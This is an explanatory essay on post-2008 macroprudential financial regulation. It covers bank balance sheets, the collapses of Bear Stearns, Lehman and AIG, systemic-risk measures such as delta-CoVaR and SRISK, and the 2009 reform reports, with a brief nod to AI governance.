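# Macroprudential Regulation after 2008: How Analysis of Systemic Risk Became Regulatory Tools, and What AI Governance Can Take from It

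## Banks, capital and the crisis of 2008

Macroprudential regulation is financial regulation that aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, whereas the older microprudential regulation aims to keep individual banks and insurers sound. Economists and central bankers had worked out much of the reasoning for the macroprudential approach before 2008, but most countries gave it legal force only after that year's financial crisis. Many of its tools act on what banks own and owe, so explaining it has to start with a balance sheet.

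### One bank's balance sheet

Suppose a bank owns assets of 100. It has borrowed 95 to pay for them, and the other 5 came from its owners.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Deposits | 65 |
| Mortgages | 50 | Short-term borrowing in the markets | 30 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | Equity | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The 5 of equity is the bank's capital. It consists mainly of what shareholders paid for their shares and the profits the bank has kept. The strictest regulatory measure, common equity tier 1 (CET1), counts little else. Capital is a source of funds, which the bank has already lent or invested along with the deposits. Farag, Harland and Nixon therefore warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, against the common phrase "holding" capital, which suggests that the money is set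 aside. Unlike debt, capital does not have to be repaid, which is why it can absorb losses.

Some losses are a normal cost of lending. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people, expects five of them to default, and breaks even by charging interest of slightly more than 5%. Capital absorbs losses beyond the expected ones, such as when many borrowers default together. If the bank in the table loses 3 of its 100 in assets, it has 97 left, still owes 95, and has 2 of equity. If it loses 6, it has 94 left, still owes 95, and is insolvent.

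The simplest measure of this danger is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, here 5%. Bankers also express this as leverage of 20 to 1. The ratio treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling builder alike, so regulators also use a risk-weighted capital ratio. They multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness and divide capital by the total. With illustrative weights of 0% for the cash and bonds, 50% for the mortgages and 100% for the company loans, risk-weighted assets are 65 and the capital ratio is 7.7%. A bank that swaps 20 of company loans for 20 of mortgages raises that ratio to 9.1% without adding capital, while its leverage ratio stays at 5%. The increase is reasonable if mortgages really are half as risky as company loans, but if they are riskier than that, the risk-weighted ratio makes the bank look safer than it is.

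A bank can also fail while its assets still exceed its debts. It funds long-term loans, such as mortgages that run for decades, with savings that depositors can withdraw at any time. This maturity mismatch leaves it open to runs. Only those who withdraw early are sure to get all their money back, so even a lender who half believes a bad rumour has reason to withdraw. Deposit insurance removes most of that motive for ordinary savers, but it does little for the pension funds, companies and other banks that lend large sums in the markets.

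Much of that market lending is repo, short for repurchase agreement. The borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next morning, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect an overnight loan secured by the bond. The lender can end it by declining to renew, or demand more security for the same cash.

If the lenders of the 30 in the table refuse to renew, the bank can use its 10 in cash and bonds but must quickly raise another 20 by selling loans. If buyers will pay only 75% of the loans' book value, it has to sell nearly 27 of them to raise 20, at a loss of almost 7. That loss exceeds its equity of 5, so a bank that was at first only illiquid, meaning short of cash to pay debts as they fell due, is now insolvent. Outsiders watching this happen often cannot tell whether the bank was only illiquid or already insolvent, since the answer depends on what the loans would have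 fetched in a calm market.

Regulators later addressed this danger with the liquidity coverage ratio. In normal times, a bank must hold enough high-quality liquid assets to cover its net cash outflows over a 30-day stress (Basel Committee, *LCR20 Calculation*, 2019). If supervisors assumed that the bank in the table would lose the whole 30 and nothing else, its ratio would be 33%, against a minimum of 100%.

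### From mortgage losses to rescue, 2007–2009

American lenders made many risky mortgages in the early 2000s, and banks packaged them into securities that they sold around the world. When house prices fell, the securities lost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US government panel that investigated the crisis and reported in 2011. Officials knew about the bad mortgages. Through the summer of 2007, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, assured the public that the trouble would stay contained. When two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed that June, officials thought them "relatively unique", although many other funds had taken on the same risks.

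An examiner going through one firm's books could easily miss the problem. The securities had high credit ratings, and Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a huge position in them would "not in any way have excited my attention". The danger depended on how many other firms had the same position, which an examiner could not learn from one firm's books.

The trouble then spread to funding. Bernanke later dated a "sea change in money market conditions" to midsummer 2007, in testimony quoted by Crane Data. The investment banks were the most exposed because they financed long-lived assets with overnight loans and had no insured deposits. Bear Stearns was the first to collapse. Its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published near-daily figures for the firm's pool of liquid assets. The pool shrank from $18.1 billion to $11.5 billion on Tuesday 11 March 2008,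 then recovered to $12.4 billion on Wednesday. It fell sharply on Thursday and kept falling on Friday, and over the weekend JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm.

Bear Stearns met its capital requirements throughout the week of its collapse. Its ratio was above the 10% at which the Federal Reserve called a bank holding company "well-capitalized", and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, wrote to international supervisors that the cause was "a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital". Cox and a colleague said, in remarks reported by Compliance Week, that lenders had refused to lend to the firm even when it offered good collateral worth more than the loan. Cox had a reason to favor this account, because his agency had judged the firm sound. His capital figure also depended on risk weights and on the values Bear Stearns assigned to its mortgage assets, which its lenders had begun to doubt.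 Even so, the episode is strong evidence against treating a capital ratio as proof that a firm is safe. Cox pointed out that commercial banks have deposit insurance and a central bank behind them, and that preventing runs was not one of the purposes for which Congress gave the SEC its powers over capital.

The remaining investment banks had the same weaknesses, and their supervisors knew it. The Federal Reserve and the SEC asked whether Lehman Brothers would have enough real capital after writing down its assets, and whether it had the cash to survive a run like the one on Bear Stearns. These were sensible questions, but they did not address which other firms would fail if Lehman did. A month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's derivative contracts created.

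*Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, published by Stories.Finance and written by a consultant who worked on the official post-mortem, reports that Lehman had $26 billion of equity and $639 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of about 4%, which was ordinary among securities firms. It identifies the immediate cause of the failure as a series of demands for collateral from the banks that cleared Lehman's trades, chiefly JPMorgan. Lehman filed for bankruptcy in the early hours of Monday 15 September 2008. The court's examiner told the House Financial Services Committee in 2010 that it was the largest bankruptcy proceeding ever filed. JPMorgan's demands were prudent for the bank itself, and a supervisor responsible only for JPMorgan would have had no reason to object.

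The insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed in the same days. It had sold derivatives that protected buyers against losses on mortgage securities, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms and risks of these derivatives. A bank that bought this protection appeared on its books to have shed the risk, but the risk had moved to AIG, which also held the risks of its other customers. According to the Commission, policymakers believed risk had been diversified when it had been concentrated.

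After Lehman failed, credit markets froze. Firms could not see one another's books, so they stopped lending. The US government had helped Bear Stearns in March and taken control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in early September. It then let Lehman fail but rescued AIG, and the Commission thought this inconsistency made the panic worse. Officials had no plan for several large firms failing together, and they improvised one with trillions of dollars of public money. By the time the Commission reported, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

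The commission's members disagreed about the cause of the crisis. The majority held that it was avoidable and that regulators had ample powers but chose not to use them, influenced by a rich industry and a belief in self-correcting markets. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, Hennessey (2011) responded by listing ten European countries where financial firms had failed in similar ways. Lobbying in Washington cannot explain a failed bank in Iceland or Denmark, and he gave more weight to inadequate international standards for capital and liquidity. The comparison is a good one, but it does not show that American regulators used the powers they had. The majority also found that officials did not fully understand how the large firms depended on one another. This finding does not quite fit the claim that regulators chose not to use their powers, because people seldom use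 a power against a danger they have not recognised.

### Two ways of regulating, and a description that came early

Eight years before Lehman Brothers failed, Andrew Crockett explained the difference between microprudential and macroprudential regulation to a conference of bank supervisors. He headed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks. His speech, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), defined each kind of regulation by its aim. Microprudential regulation aims to limit the likelihood that individual institutions fail, chiefly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential regulation aims to limit the cost to the economy when significant parts of the financial system fail. Crockett compared the system to an investor's portfolio. A microprudential supervisor gives equal and separate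 attention to every security, while a macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, and therefore which securities make up a large share of it and which would fall together.

The two also differ over where danger comes from. Microprudential supervisors take the state of the economy as given, while on the macroprudential view, what banks do collectively helps to shape it. If the bank in the table above loses 1, it has 4 of equity against 99 of assets, and its leverage ratio drops to about 4%. It can return to 5% by raising 1 of new equity or by cutting its assets to 80. A microprudential supervisor has no reason to prefer either. But if every bank cuts its assets this way in a recession, about a fifth of all bank lending disappears, borrowers who were sound begin to default, and the banks lose more. Brookings' *What are macroprudential tools?* uses the same choice to explain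 why firm-by-firm rules can make a system less stable. It also gives the example of a clearing house, a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. A clearing house that refills its emergency fund by calling on its members looks safer afterwards, but its members then have less money for other clearing houses they may have to support.

Crockett summarized the microprudential view as "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound." He objected that regulators need not prevent every failure, because an occasional one does little harm and preventing all of them weakens market discipline. He added that the approach may still fail to keep the system stable, because the steps each firm takes to stay sound can hurt the others. At the BIS, Borio (2003) developed the contrast between the microprudential and macroprudential approaches in *Towards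 a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* He later divided the macroprudential task into two dimensions: how risk in the whole system grows and shrinks over time, and how it is spread among firms at any one moment.

Crockett's audience mattered because supervisors like these write the world's rules on bank capital, through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The governors of ten central banks created the Committee in the 1970s, after the German bank Herstatt failed. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to KNF's *International organizations*, an overview by Poland's financial supervisor. The Committee agrees minimum standards by consensus. Its decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*, but members promise to write the standards into their own law by an agreed date and may go further. Crockett noted that in 2000 the capital minimum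 for a given set of risks was the same however much the economy depended on the bank.

Some of the Committee's members had long worried about the wider system. The word "macroprudential" goes back to its discussions in the late 1970s, when bank lending to developing countries was growing fast. Yet Crockett's speech changed little by itself, and he had named the lack of sufficient agreement on "diagnosis, remedies and allocation of responsibilities" as the obstacle. Four years later, the BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) judged that the available indicators only added up data on individual firms and did not show how risks were distributed or how firms' reactions might combine. In October 2006, nine months before the money markets came under strain, Knight's *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* described progress but still found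 analytical, institutional and political hurdles. Hardly anyone outside the BIS, the United Nations and a few academics had supported rules that tighten in a boom, according to *Building on the counter cyclical consensus*, a paper written during the crisis. Spain was the exception and had adopted such a rule.

None of these people predicted Lehman's failure, and the speeches did not specify what to measure or who should act on the result. But they had described the general mechanism correctly and in public, to the officials best placed to use it. This raises the question of what else is needed, beyond a correct description of a systemic danger, before anyone can act on it. People concerned with artificial intelligence now ask the same question about harms that could arise from many AI systems and their users together, even if each system seems safe when tested alone.

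## What economists mean by systemic risk

In April 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked international bodies how to decide which financial firms and markets were systemically important. Most G20 members had no formal definition of the term. The IMF, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published one in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. A service counts as disrupted if customers cannot get it or if its price jumps. According to *Tamers of Finance* (James, 2023), a dissertation on the politics of macroprudential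 policy, officials and academics have since largely converged on this wording.

An event must meet both halves of the definition to count as systemic. If a bank fails and its customers move to other banks, the real economy hardly suffers, so the failure is not systemic. A war that ruins an economy while its banks go on lending and making payments is not systemic either, because the financial system did not cause the damage.

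Systemic risk is easy to confuse with systematic risk, which is the risk that an investor cannot remove by diversifying. Nearly all shares fall in a recession, for instance, and shareholders accept this risk in exchange for higher average returns. The fall becomes systemic only if it stops banks from lending or interrupts some other financial service.

Contagion, in which one firm's trouble causes another's, is only one route to a systemic crisis. Banks that have all made the same bad loans can fail together even if none of them causes another's failure. A well-known firm can also fail without causing a systemic crisis. Barings, an old British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after one trader's losses, and the rest of the financial system kept working. The IMF, BIS and FSB pointed out that firms too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they get into trouble at the same time.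 They added that a firm's importance changes with conditions, because in a panic even a minor failure can make lenders doubt other firms.

### Why the dot-com crash spared the banks

The fall in American technology shares after 2000 suggests that the size of the first loss is a poor guide to the size of the crisis. Equitable Growth's *Major Malinvestments Do Not Have to Produce Large Depressions* puts the underlying losses at about eight times those on subprime mortgages and home-equity loans for houses in the desert between Los Angeles and Albuquerque. Yet unemployment rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, far less than after 2008. The loss estimate is rough and covers only part of the mortgage market.

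The dot-com and housing crashes differed in who bore the losses. Dot-com investors had bought shares knowing that the price could fall. Their losses, described in Conversable Economist's *Why didn't dot-com crash hurt like housing crash did* (2011), were large but did not bankrupt many households or firms. Mortgages are debts, so when homeowners could not pay, the loss passed to lenders and holders of mortgage securities. Many of these were banks with little equity and a lot of short-term borrowing.

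Falls in share prices are not always harmless to banks, however. Japan's 1990 crash reached the country's largest banks because they were among the biggest shareholders, as Money and Banking's *It's the leverage, stupid* (2014) points out. Broader evidence also suggests that debt makes crashes worse. Providence Business News' *The reason debt bubbles are worse than stock bubbles* reports a study by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor of falls in share and house prices in 17 countries since 1870, which found that the amount of bank lending mattered a great deal to how severe the crashes were.

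The definition is hard to apply to the housing crash. Families who had borrowed heavily against their homes would have cut their spending after 2007 even if every bank had been healthy. The IMF, BIS and FSB would call that a wealth effect and reserve "systemic" for the damage from disrupted credit. Economists still disagree about how much of the damage each caused. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi stress household debt, while Ben Bernanke stresses the panic among lenders. If Mian and Sufi are right, stronger banks alone would have prevented less of the recession than Bernanke's account implies.

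### Build-up over time, distribution across firms

The build-up of risk over time is the harder of Borio's two dimensions to measure. Crockett observed that the usual indicators look best near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest. Asset prices are high, lenders charge risky borrowers little extra, and banks set aside little money for bad loans. He thought it more useful to say that risk rises in booms, as debts accumulate, and materialises in recessions, rather than that it falls in booms and rises in recessions, as people commonly say. He argued that market participants rank borrowers against one another fairly well but are much worse at noticing when all borrowers have become riskier.

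The distribution of risk across firms depends on their size, their debts to one another and the assets they hold in common. Much of the earlier literature had concentrated on debts between banks, through which one failure could cause the next. Borio accepted that this could happen but thought the costliest crises came from common exposures. His examples included the banking crises of Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s. The two dimensions also call for different remedies. Having banks build up capital in good times addresses the cycle, while setting tighter standards for the firms that add most to the total risk addresses its distribution.

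### How losses spread

The standard model of interbank contagion is Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale's *Financial Contagion* (2000). Banks in several regions keep deposits with one another, because customers in one region may want cash when customers elsewhere do not. This works as long as the banks together have enough cash. If they do not, each withdraws its deposits from the others, until some bank has to liquidate long-term investments at a loss and cannot repay in full.

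How far a bank's failure spreads depends on who lent to whom. Suppose a failure costs the bank's lenders a total of 6, and each lender has equity of 5. If one bank made all the loans, it fails too. If three banks shared them equally, each loses 2 and survives. Sharing the loans protects the lenders only up to a point, because a total loss of 18 would cost each of the three banks 6, and they would all fail.

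Banks can acquire the same exposures by trying to reduce their own risk. If one bank lends only to shipping companies and another only to property developers, they might swap half their loans. Each is then less likely to fail in an ordinary bad year for one industry, but a year bad enough to make one fail will make both fail. Crockett also mentioned a less creditable reason for common exposures, that managers copy their competitors in the hope of limiting the blame if things go wrong.

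Fire sales, which are forced sales at low prices, spread losses between banks that have never dealt with each other. If the bank in the earlier example loses 1 and shrinks to restore its 5% leverage ratio, it must sell 19 of its remaining 99 in assets and use the money to repay debt. If many banks do this at once, prices fall. The table shows the effect of a 1% fall.

| | Assets | Equity | Leverage ratio | Must sell |
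|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0 |
| After a loss of 1 | 99 | 4 | 4.04% | 19 |
| After selling 19 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0 |
| After prices fall by 1% | 79.2 | 3.2 | 4.04% | 15.2 |
| After selling 15.2 | 64 | 3.2 | 5% | 0 |

Each further 1% fall makes the bank shrink by another fifth. This arithmetic is deliberately harsh in assuming that the bank never raises new equity or lets its ratio slip, though it leaves out any discount on the assets sold. In practice, sales stop when investors with money of their own find prices attractive, or when a regulator relaxes the rule that forces the selling. In 2002, according to Knight, Britain's Financial Services Authority eased a stress-test requirement so that life insurers would not have to dump shares into a falling market. A bank that starts with more capital also has to sell less. With 10 of equity and a target ratio of 10%, it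 sells only 9 after the same loss.

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin called the general phenomenon endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create by reacting to one another. They compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, which put them in step with each other and made the bridge sway more.

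In finance, the adjustment often works through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. Many banks calculate VaR from recent price movements and limit how much of it their traders can take on. When prices become more volatile, the estimate rises and traders sell to get back under their limits, which makes prices even more volatile. An estimate that may have been accurate for one trader acting alone therefore fails when everyone uses it.

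### The externality argument for regulation

An externality is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Economists who favor macroprudential regulation mostly rely on an argument of this kind. It has four premises:

1. A bank that fails, or sells assets in a hurry, harms people who never dealt with it.
2. Because the bank does not pay for this harm, it borrows more and keeps less cash than would be best for society.
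3. The people at risk cannot protect themselves by private contract.
4. Regulators can write rules that prevent more harm than they cause.

Fire-sale prices determine how much other firms can borrow, because lenders accept assets as security. A sound company that loses its credit line abandons projects worth doing, and nobody gains from that. Where borrowing depends on collateral, as it did in the repo markets of 2008, I think this answers the objection that the harm to outsiders is just a change in prices. The objection is that price changes hurt people all the time, as when a new bakery reduces the profits of the old one, and that whoever buys cheaply in a fire sale gains what the seller loses.

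Others accept that banks take too much risk but blame government rescues, arguing that creditors would watch banks more carefully without them. Borio answered that financial crises are older than extensive government safety nets, and that governments built them largely in response to the crises between the world wars. This shows that safety nets are not the only cause, but it doesn't show how much of the risk-taking before 2008 they encouraged. Borio agreed that they had often contributed. Requiring banks to fund themselves with more equity would help under either explanation, because it makes banks bear more of their own losses, as CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Economic dynamics* explains, and also makes a bailout less likely.

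Private bargaining sometimes works. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse in 1998, a group of large banks put in new money to avoid a disorderly failure. But there were only a few banks, they could identify one another, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together. A shopkeeper who will lose her overdraft in a future crisis does not know which bank's borrowing will cause the crisis, and could not negotiate with that bank even if she did.

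The claim that regulators will do more good than harm is the weakest of the four, and supporters of regulation acknowledge many of the difficulties with it. In *Systemic risk, crises, and macroprudential regulation*, Freixas, Laeven and Peydró (2015) described the measurement of systemic risk as still in its infancy. They also warned that rules for banks can push risk into less regulated firms, and that the benefits of booms make governments reluctant to restrain them. An externality is a reason to look for a good rule, but showing that a particular rule is good requires evidence about that rule.

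### Measuring one firm's contribution

Regulating firms according to the harm they could do to the system requires some estimate of that harm. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a measure they called delta-CoVaR, where "Co" stands for "conditional". It extends value-at-risk from a single firm to the system:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(system | firm in distress) − CoVaR(system | firm in its normal state)

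Each CoVaR is the loss that the financial system will exceed with some small probability, such as 1%, given the state of the firm. "Distress" means that the firm has suffered a loss equal to its own value-at-risk, and "normal" means its median result. Suppose the 1% CoVaR is 4% of the system's value when the firm is in its normal state and 7% when it is in distress. Delta-CoVaR is the difference, 3 percentage points. Delta-CoVaR measures a statistical association, usually estimated from share prices, so it can be high because the firm harms others or because the same events harm them all.

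SRISK, which Viral Acharya, Christian Brownlees, Robert Engle and colleagues developed, estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a severe market crash:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

- k is the share of its assets that the firm needs as capital.
- D is the book value of its debt.
- W is the market value of its equity today.
- LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of that equity value the firm would be expected to lose if the whole market fell sharply, for example by 40% over six months.

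If a firm has debt of 900 and equity worth 100, and k is 8% and LRMES is 50%, the crash reduces its equity to 50 and its assets to 950. It needs equity of 76, which is 8% of its assets, so its shortfall is 26. The formula gives the same answer (72 − 46 = 26).

The main criticism of such measures is that they rise too late. In a boom, investors might value the same firm's equity at 150, and after several calm years its estimated LRMES might drop to 40%. SRISK would then be 72 − 82.8, or about −11, which indicates a capital surplus even though the firm's debts have not changed. The IMF (2010) warned that capital charges tied to measured systemic risk could therefore be procyclical, falling in booms and rising in downturns. Share prices are also noisy because they reflect investors' moods and hopes of a government rescue, and they are unavailable for firms without traded shares.

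In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret examined how well these indicators performed from the panic of 1907 to the bank failures of 2023. They found them especially good at ranking firms within an episode of stress, but less good at measuring the episode's overall severity. Two of the three helped invent the measures, which makes their finding of a weakness somewhat more credible. A regulator could reasonably use SRISK to decide which banks to examine first in a crisis, but should not take a low reading as a sign that no crisis is coming.

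### Warnings before 2008, and why few tools followed

*The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) dates the first recorded use of the word "macroprudential" to a June 1979 meeting of the Basel Committee's forerunner. The chairman, Peter Cooke, used it to describe bank-level problems that had grown large enough to affect the wider economy. A Bank of England paper that October gave an example that still holds, in which each bank's lending can grow at a sustainable rate while total lending grows too fast to be sustained.

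In 1980, the first draft of a public statement by the G10 central bank governors mentioned the macroprudential view. The final version did not, because some officials feared that it would make supervisors' work look inadequate. The word "macroprudential" did not appear in a public document until 1986, and it stayed obscure for another two decades. Clement found about 5,000 references to it on the internet from 2000 to 2007, and 123,000 from the roughly two years that followed.

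By the early 2000s the warnings were more specific. In 2001, Danielsson, Shin and several colleagues criticised Basel II, the planned revision of the international capital standard. The plan tied a bank's required capital more closely to the estimated riskiness of its loans. Because estimated risk rises in a recession, banks would need more capital just when it was hardest to raise. Borio cited evidence that capital requirements might swing by around 30% over a normal business cycle.

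*Whither monetary and financial stability?* (Borio and White, 2004) brought the BIS's concerns to the central bankers' annual conference at Jackson Hole in 2003. Two years later, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told the same conference that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking risks of rare but severe losses and for copying one another. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite".

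Borio and his colleague Philip Lowe found a promising indicator of banking crises. They studied 38 crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999, looking for years in which share prices and the ratio of credit to national income were both well above trend. This signal predicted 55% of the crises over a three-year horizon and misclassified only about one observation in 20.

The warnings led to little action, partly because the people giving them were unsure themselves. White (2006), in *Procyclicality in the financial system*, called a bad outcome "only a possibility". Borio thought it too early for concrete proposals and saw reasons for cautious optimism about Basel II. Knight described the underlying difficulty in 2006. When debts and house prices stay high for years, the danger may be growing, or there may never have been any.

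The other obstacles were institutional and political. Many supervisors were legally required to protect depositors but not the financial system as a whole. Accounting and tax authorities controlled some of the relevant rules and had other aims. A country that tightened its standards alone might lose business to foreign branches that it did not supervise. Restraining a boom is also unpopular with nearly everyone profiting from it.

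Knight noted that several authorities in Asia and Europe had nevertheless tightened limits on mortgages or capital requirements when credit grew quickly. The best-known case is Spain, where the central bank introduced dynamic provisioning in 2000. Banks normally set aside money for bad loans when the losses become visible, which makes profits look best at the top of a boom. Spain's rule instead based the amount on average losses over past business cycles.

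Suppose a bank's losses average 1% of its loans a year. In a good year with losses of 0.3%, the bank still records a cost of 1% and puts the remaining 0.7% in a reserve. In a bad year with losses of 2.5%, it can draw 1.5% from the reserve, if the good years have built up enough.

Accountants disliked the rule because it made banks record losses that had not yet happened, and tax officials worried that the provisions would reduce taxable profits. Spain could go ahead partly because its central bank both supervised the banks and set their accounting rules. Its economists knew roughly what economists elsewhere knew, which suggests that other countries were held back by more than limited knowledge. The reserves later softened the fall in lending, though they were far too small to prevent Spain's banking crisis.

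## The reports of 2009 that turned diagnosis into proposals

The Group of Thirty, a private club of senior central bankers, financiers and economists, began work on *Financial Reform* (2009) in July 2008, two months before Lehman Brothers failed. That October the British chancellor asked Adair Turner, the new chairman of the country's financial regulator, to explain the crisis and recommend changes, which he did in the Financial Services Authority's *The Turner Review* (2009). The same month, the president of the European Commission asked Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF, for advice on European supervision, and the de Larosière Group (2009) reported in February. All three reports were out by the end of March 2009, each with a long list of proposals for governments.

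Five economists wrote a fourth report, *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), usually called the Geneva Report. They wanted to rebuild bank regulation from economic principles. In their view, it had mostly grown by closing whatever loophole the last scandal exposed. They had a conference draft ready on 6 January 2009, less than four months after Lehman's bankruptcy.

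They could work fast because most of them already knew the subject. Andrew Crockett, who had explained the macroprudential approach to supervisors in 2000, was now at JPMorgan Chase and worked on both the Geneva Report and the Group of Thirty's project. Two of his co-authors on the Geneva Report, Charles Goodhart and Hyun Song Shin, had signed the 2001 warning about Basel II. De Larosière also sat on the Group of Thirty's working party, alongside people from Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, and a vice-chairman of AIG. The working party recommended higher capital for banks, even though its members' employers gave it reasons to go easy on large firms, but it did not say how much higher.

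American academics and officials soon added their own proposals. The Squam Lake group, 15 finance economists who included Shin and Raghuram Rajan, began publishing a series of short papers in the spring. They wanted central banks to oversee the whole system and banks to hold more capital if they were large, held assets that were hard to sell, or borrowed short-term. In June the US Treasury published *A New Foundation*, which blamed the crisis partly on the lack of a regulator responsible for the whole system. It proposed a council of regulators, stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve of any firm whose failure could threaten the system, and a procedure for winding up such firms. The Bank of England published its discussion paper *The role of macroprudential policy* in November.

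### Gaps in the rules, or bad rules

The reports all rejected the idea that a system is safe if each firm in it looks safe, but they disagreed about how regulation had failed. The Group of Thirty stressed gaps in what regulators covered. At the start of 2008 the United States had eight very large financial firms outside ordinary banking that regulators should have treated as important to the system. These were five investment banks, AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and none of them survived the year in its old form.

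Brunnermeier and colleagues called this kind of explanation "an incorrect diagnosis". Highly regulated banks in well-regulated countries had been at the centre of the crisis, so applying the existing rules to more firms would spread rules that had already failed. The de Larosière Group also found that regulated firms had caused most of the trouble, and reported that many had leverage above 30 to 1 and some had leverage as high as 60 to 1.

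Both sides could point to real cases. AIG had escaped effective supervision of its derivatives business, while Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007, was a supervised bank that funded long mortgages with short-term borrowing. The disagreement mattered because closing gaps means extending the law to more firms, while fixing rules that amplify booms means rewriting them. Governments ended up doing some of each.

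Turner and de Larosière also looked for causes in the world economy. The Financial Services Authority traced the boom partly to high saving in countries such as China, which pushed down the return on safe investments. Long-dated British government bonds yielded more than 3% a year above inflation in 1990, but less than 2% in the years before the crisis. Pension funds and insurers therefore looked for anything that paid slightly more and seemed almost as safe, and banks created such investments from mortgages. The de Larosière Group put more of the blame on low interest rates, especially American ones. Bank regulators could not control Chinese saving or American interest rates, but they could make banks better able to survive the booms that such conditions encourage.

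### From diagnosis to rule

Countries also needed a body to turn national proposals into common ones. The G7 had created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, with Crockett as its first chairman, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share information. At their London summit on 2 April 2009, the G20 leaders replaced it with the Financial Stability Board (FSB). They added the large emerging economies as members and gave the new board a wider mandate, which included monitoring macroprudential policy. The FSB works through agreement, published reviews and deadlines that the G20 endorses. It has no legal power over its members or any bank.

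Brunnermeier and colleagues were skeptical of calls for global regulation and wrote that "more international meetings would not have averted the crisis". Credit booms start at different times in different countries, so they wanted each country to set its own extra charges under shared principles. They thought this would be especially useful in the euro area, where one interest rate serves economies in very different conditions.

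In July 2010, the US Congress passed a revised version of the Treasury's plan as the Dodd-Frank Act. Writing that September, Goodhart (2011) noted in *The Emerging New Architecture of Financial Regulation* that the Basel Committee and the FSB were due to present their own conclusions to the G20 in Seoul in November. The table shows the rules that came from the main diagnoses, in the form legislators and regulators first adopted.

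| Diagnosis | Indicator | Lever | Who must comply | Who decides | Resulting law or standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks lend too much in booms and too little in slumps | Credit-to-GDP gap, plus judgment | Countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | Banks lending in the country | National authority | Basel III (2010) |
| Some banks' failures would damage the whole system | Score for size, links to other firms and similar features | Capital surcharge | Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) | Basel Committee sets the method, FSB publishes the list, national regulators enforce | Basel Committee rules (2011) |
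| Dangerous firms can lie outside bank regulation | Harm that the firm's distress could cause | Designation, with stricter rules | Large nonbank financial firms | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
| Banks fund long-term assets with short-term debt | Liquid assets against 30-day outflows; stable funding against long-term assets | Minimum liquidity ratios | Banks, chiefly large international ones | National supervisors | Basel III (2010) |
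| Risk weights can hide heavy borrowing | Capital divided by total exposure | Minimum leverage ratio | Banks | National supervisors | Basel III (2010) |
| Past losses are a poor guide to the next severe recession | Capital left after a hypothetical downturn | Stress tests and limits on dividends | Large US banks | Federal Reserve | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) and Federal Reserve rule (2011) |
| Nobody is responsible for the system as a whole | Analysis of risks across firms and markets | Warnings, recommendations and, in Britain, directions | Mainly other public authorities | European Systemic Risk Board; Financial Policy Committee | EU regulation (2010); UK Financial Services Act (2012) |

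The rules rely on figures from banks' accounts and national statistics, and on officials' judgment. None of these indicators is a market-based measure of systemic risk such as delta-CoVaR or SRISK.

Some diagnoses led to weaker proposals than reformers had wanted. *De Larosière Group recommends reform of regulation and supervision* (Topi and Haajanen, 2009) summarised the plan to place Europe's macroprudential supervision under the auspices of the European Central Bank. On the day the group's report was published, Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the plan had disappointed those who hoped for a simpler structure with stronger powers, and that governments might resist even this plan because they would lose some control over regulation. The group had chosen a body that could issue warnings rather than binding orders, which made the plan easier to adopt but also easier to ignore.

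### Capital that rises in a boom

The most clearly documented idea is that banks should be required to hold more capital in good times. The Group of Thirty proposed a loose version of this. Regulators would publish a wide range instead of a single minimum, and banks would operate near the top of it when markets were exuberant. If the range ran from 8% to 12%, a bank would aim for about 12% in a boom and could fall towards 8% in a recession. The plan's weakness is that supervisors have to recognise exuberance and then insist that banks hold the extra capital, which they had just failed to do.

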